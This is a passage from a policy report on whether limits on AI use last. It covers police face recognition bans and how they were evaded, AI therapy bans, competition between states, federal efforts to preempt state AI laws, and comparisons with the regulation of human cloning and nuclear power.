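Moral opposition to lethal autonomy therefore barely extends to other military AI. A belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support (+0.63 for all six uses together), followed by a general willingness to use military force. Surprisingly, people who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, but the survey could not test this explanation.

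These results differ somewhat from the pattern in civilian life. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to be more sceptical when they think AI is replacing human judgment or threatening civil liberties, for example in security and surveillance. People in the nine-country survey accepted most military uses, perhaps because a person made the final decision in most of the lethal cases they were asked about.

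The survey probably understates opposition to autonomous weapons. It described the fully autonomous system as a defence system, and people might object more to a machine sent to find and kill. Ipsos also collected the answers in January 2026, a month before the war on Iran, so participants had not heard about Minab when they rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes.

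## Do limits on where AI may work last?

Legislators can repeal a limit on AI, those it restricts can get around it, and a higher level of government can override it. American bans on police face recognition offer the longest record of how this happens, because the first dates from 2019.

### Which face recognition bans survived

San Francisco was the first major US city to ban its own government from using face recognition, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). About 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts no new bans in 2022 or 2023.

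Most of these 23 or so city bans appear to be still on the books. Several other limits have weakened.

| Place | Original limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | Three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, from 2020 | Expired at the end of 2022 |
| Vermont | Ban on police use until the legislature approves it, 2020 | Legislators allowed it for child sexual exploitation cases in 2021 |
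| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | The council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in July 2022 |
| Virginia | Near-total ban on use by local police, 2021 | Legislators replaced it with conditions from July 2022 |

*U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, May 2022) attributes the retreat to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. In New Orleans, homicides over the previous two years were 67% higher than in the two years before, and the police superintendent said officers needed the technology to solve them. The ban is unlikely to have caused the rise, because it began partway through the period and murders rose by nearly 30% across the country in 2020. But a council under pressure to act on crime could lift the ban quickly and easily.

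A limit with an end date can lapse without a repeal vote if legislators cannot agree. California's ban had an end date, and CPO Magazine reports that an attempt to make it permanent failed. In 2023 a legislator who had co-sponsored the ban proposed a bill to permit police use of facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) backed a rival bill to keep it out of body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

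Virginia's new law lets police use a face recognition system that is at least 98% accurate in federal tests. Police may not track people live, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Washington State had already taken a similar approach in 2020. Green notes that its agencies may use face recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". By the end of 2024 about 15 states had laws limiting police use, mostly through conditions of this kind, so these states now depend on human reviewers in a way that the early bans did not.

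Local opposition has revived since then. In February 2026 more than 60 Milwaukee residents attended a hearing on face recognition, and the police responded by banning it "for now" (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). The police imposed that ban on themselves and can lift it. City councils have also opposed other cameras. The San Diego council voted against surveillance cameras in November (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). The Providence council voted in December to stop police from using Flock licence-plate readers, but the mayor has promised a veto (Focal News, 2026, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers, Setting Up Veto Fight*).

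### Ways round the bans

A ban that stays in force may still allow some of the uses it was meant to stop. By January 2021, police in cities with facial recognition bans were already pointing out loopholes, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, exempts databases that other governments run.

The simplest way for police to get round a ban on facial recognition is to ask another force to run the search. In 2024 the Washington Post found that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since their city's 2020 ban. San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five.

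New Orleans police instead used a private camera network. The 2022 ordinance let them use facial recognition to search for particular suspects in violent crimes, not to scan everyone who walked past. But from early 2023, a non-profit group's cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans facial recognition cameras* (2025) made the practice public.

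Even so, a ban that is sometimes evaded can greatly reduce use. New York, which has no ban, ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, from the campaign site Ban the Scan. That is at least 60 a year for every 100,000 residents, compared with less than one known search a year per 100,000 for Austin and San Francisco. Journalists surely missed some searches for those two cities, but the bans made no difference only if they missed more than 99% of them.

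Limits on police use of face recognition are hard to check because many forces keep poor records. Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reported that the ACLU asked Milwaukee police about their use of face recognition and waited five months to learn that they did not track requests in individual investigations. A search of the city's email found the term in 196,688 messages. In Long Beach, California, police reportedly ran more than 4,000 face recognition searches between 2009 and 2020 without entering a criminal case number for any of them, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*.

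### Evidence on crime and wrongful arrests

The strongest evidence for lifting the bans comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. They studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police forces adopted face recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in crime after a city adopted it with the change over the same years in cities that had not. Violent felonies and homicides fell in the adopting cities relative to the others, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow.

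This design controls for fixed differences between cities and for trends they all share, but it cannot fully separate the effects of face recognition from those of anything else a police force began at the same time, such as a new homicide unit. Johnson and colleagues had also published a less favourable result in 2022, when a comparison of more than 1,000 cities linked the technology to wider racial gaps in arrests. Neither paper tested what happens when a city bans face recognition after using it.

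New Orleans offers a rough test of lifting a ban. According to a 2023 Politico investigation, police there ran only 15 facial recognition searches in most of the first year after the council let them resume. Six searches produced a match, three of those matches were wrong, and police made one arrest. Homicides in the city fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, but 15 searches could hardly explain that, and homicides also fell steeply in Boston, which kept its ban.

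The evidence on wrongful arrests consists of known cases. In April 2026 the ACLU counted more than a dozen people whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition. These cases prove that the harm is real but don't show how common it is, because whether a case becomes known depends on the victim learning that software was involved and on a lawyer or reporter taking an interest. To find out whether bans prevent such arrests, researchers would need the number of searches and mistaken arrests in cities with and without bans.

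### When people use an ordinary chatbot as a therapist

A ban on AI therapy is harder to enforce than limits on police departments, which are easy to identify, because millions of people already have a general-purpose model on their phones.

Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which suggests 5.4 million people nationally. The share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. More than nine in ten users called the advice helpful, although this does not show that the advice improved their health.

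Such conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but there are many of them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million of the roughly 2.6 billion sent each day. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

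A law that bans the sale of therapy apps does not cover any of these conversations unless it defines the domain more broadly, and each definition misses different cases.

| What defines the domain | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer built the system for | Nevada's ban on AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care | A general chatbot that gives the same advice |
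| What the seller claims | Tennessee's rule on advertising | A chatbot that counsels people without claiming to be qualified |
| Who uses the system | California's AB 1979, which binds health providers | People who use a chatbot at home |
| What the conversation is for | Illinois's broad definition of therapy | Little on paper, but conversations are private and therapy shades into friendly advice |

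Rules about users are the easiest to enforce, because a hospital or a police force has managers, records and something to lose. But these rules can still prohibit uses nobody had in mind. San Francisco's facial recognition ban made it unlawful for city staff to have iPhones with face unlock, and the city had to amend it in December 2019.

A legislature could instead require general chatbots to recognise therapy and decline to provide it, much as the EU now expects image generators to block fake nudes. Suppose 1 million of 100 million conversations are therapy, and a filter catches 90% of those but also 2% of the rest. The filter would correctly end 900,000 conversations and wrongly end 1.98 million, so more than two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Some correct refusals would also leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. The state would need very good oversight of individual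 AI decisions to enforce a ban this way, and people could still download a model without the filter.

The therapy bans may therefore last for years yet affect only a small part of what people use AI for. They are still useful if the main danger is that a clinic will replace its therapists or a company will persuade patients that its chatbot is a therapist, but much less so if the danger is dependence on chatbots in general.

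### Competition between companies and between states

When a law limits where AI may work, every competitor in the state must obey it, so companies need not fear losing customers to a rival there. But the state then has to worry about losing business to other states.

Colorado's experience suggests how this can weaken a law. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate, but it did not ban anything. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation, and legislators postponed it in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the federal government joined the case. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version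 removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but state politicians had doubts about the law long before the case began.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that governors in other states vetoed or derailed wide-ranging bills they thought too onerous for the industry, and that legislators returned with narrower ones on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks.

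Limits can also spread from state to state. Rhode Island, for example, copied Illinois's therapy law. Bans on local services are probably less vulnerable to competition between states than duties on developers, because a developer can threaten to invest elsewhere, while a therapist's patients mostly stay where they are. Therapists may also welcome the ban.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

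Under *preemption*, a valid act of Congress overrides state laws that conflict with it. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to use this power, or something like it, against state AI laws.

1. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, identifies the provision as Section 43201(c). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, adopting an amendment from the Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credits a few Republicans who worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days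 later, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* recounts.
2. In November 2025 Republicans tried again, Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. A report on the attempt by the Center for American Progress says that House leaders considered attaching the measure to the annual defence bill. Congress passed the defence bill without it.
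3. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws within 90 days, and to deny the states that had them some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.
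4. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. It was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Commerce Department had still not published its list in late April, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.
5. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reports that it would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new rulemaking agency.
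6. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against Colorado. It argued that forcing companies to prevent unintentional discrimination violates the constitutional right to equal protection. Colorado replaced the law three weeks later.
7. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.
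8. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. It holds that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority.
9. In September Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
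10. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary, with the full text still to come, as Targeted News Service noted. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would make the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would stand.

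By early December 2026 none of these attempts had produced a federal statute overriding state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes federal minimum standards more likely than a moratorium on state AI laws, although Trump could veto them.

The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal rules, unfairly burdens trade between states or breaks the Constitution in some other way. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), Ropes & Gray expects these arguments to face significant obstacles. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

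The effect of these proposals on domain decisions depends on whether they cover building AI or using it. The ten-year moratorium covered both, and would probably have stopped states from enforcing their therapy bans against AI companies. The June draft, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, would leave alone laws on the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI. The FRONTIER Act would also leave alone rules for the organisations and people who use AI. A ban on police face recognition is safer still, because even Trump's proposed national law would exempt a state's own use of AI.

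Federal threats can deter states from regulating AI even without a statute or a court ruling. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. States have also turned to companion chatbots as a safer subject, because the order exempts child safety, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. This may help explain why so many states have regulated companion chatbots and so few have closed domains to AI.

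### Human cloning and nuclear power

Some limits on earlier technologies have lasted for decades. In 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

Britain's cloning rule dealt with a problem much like that of general-purpose models, because the same technique can produce a cloned embryo for research or, in principle, a baby. Parliament let licensed scientists create the embryos but made it a crime to place one in a womb. A single physical act therefore separates the permitted purpose from the forbidden one, whereas no such act marks the point at which a chatbot's advice becomes therapy.

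Bans may only partly explain why nobody is known to have cloned a baby, since that is also true in the United States, which has no federal law against it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, a failure rate that few parents or doctors would accept. Most people who want children also have easier ways to have them.

Nuclear power had far more customers, and limits on it have had mixed results. Germany decided to abandon it, later extended the life of its reactors, reversed that extension after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and closed the last three in April 2023. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its reactors by 2025, but the Belgian parliament repealed it in May 2025, after the war in Ukraine had raised fears about energy supplies. Neither country had trouble enforcing its limit, because nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret, but they differed in whether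 politicians still wanted the limit once it became expensive.

| | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Police face recognition | Chatbots as therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the use? | Usually, since a genetic test would reveal a clone | Yes | Rarely, unless police log searches | Rarely |
| Who can supply it? | A few specialised laboratories | A few builders and licensed operators | Several companies, other police forces and private networks | Large AI companies, and anyone with a downloaded model |
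| Military value | Little | Some, because related technology can make bomb material | High | Little as therapy, but high for the underlying models |
| Demand | Very small | Large | Large among police | Large |
| Has the limit lasted? | Yes | In Germany, but not in Belgium | Mostly in cities, less well in states | The bans are too new to judge |

Limits on AI are easier to enforce when its use is visible and it has few suppliers, and people are less eager to repeal them when demand is low. Low military value helps in both ways because it gives governments less reason to exempt themselves. AI therapy is hard to observe, has many suppliers and is in demand. Police face recognition lacks all four advantages, yet most city bans on it have survived, so these conditions help limits last but aren't necessary.

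Germany's limit also became harder to reverse with time, because engineers began taking the reactors apart. A ban on software doesn't become harder to reverse in this way, since a police force can regain face recognition within a day of a council vote, as long as a supplier will sell it.

Governments can supply one of the missing conditions themselves. A city could require police to record every facial recognition search, including those that other forces and private groups run for them, and have an outside auditor publish the totals. Its council could then see whether a ban was working before deciding whether to keep it. The same method would work for hospitals and insurers, which already keep records of their decisions, but not for a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot.
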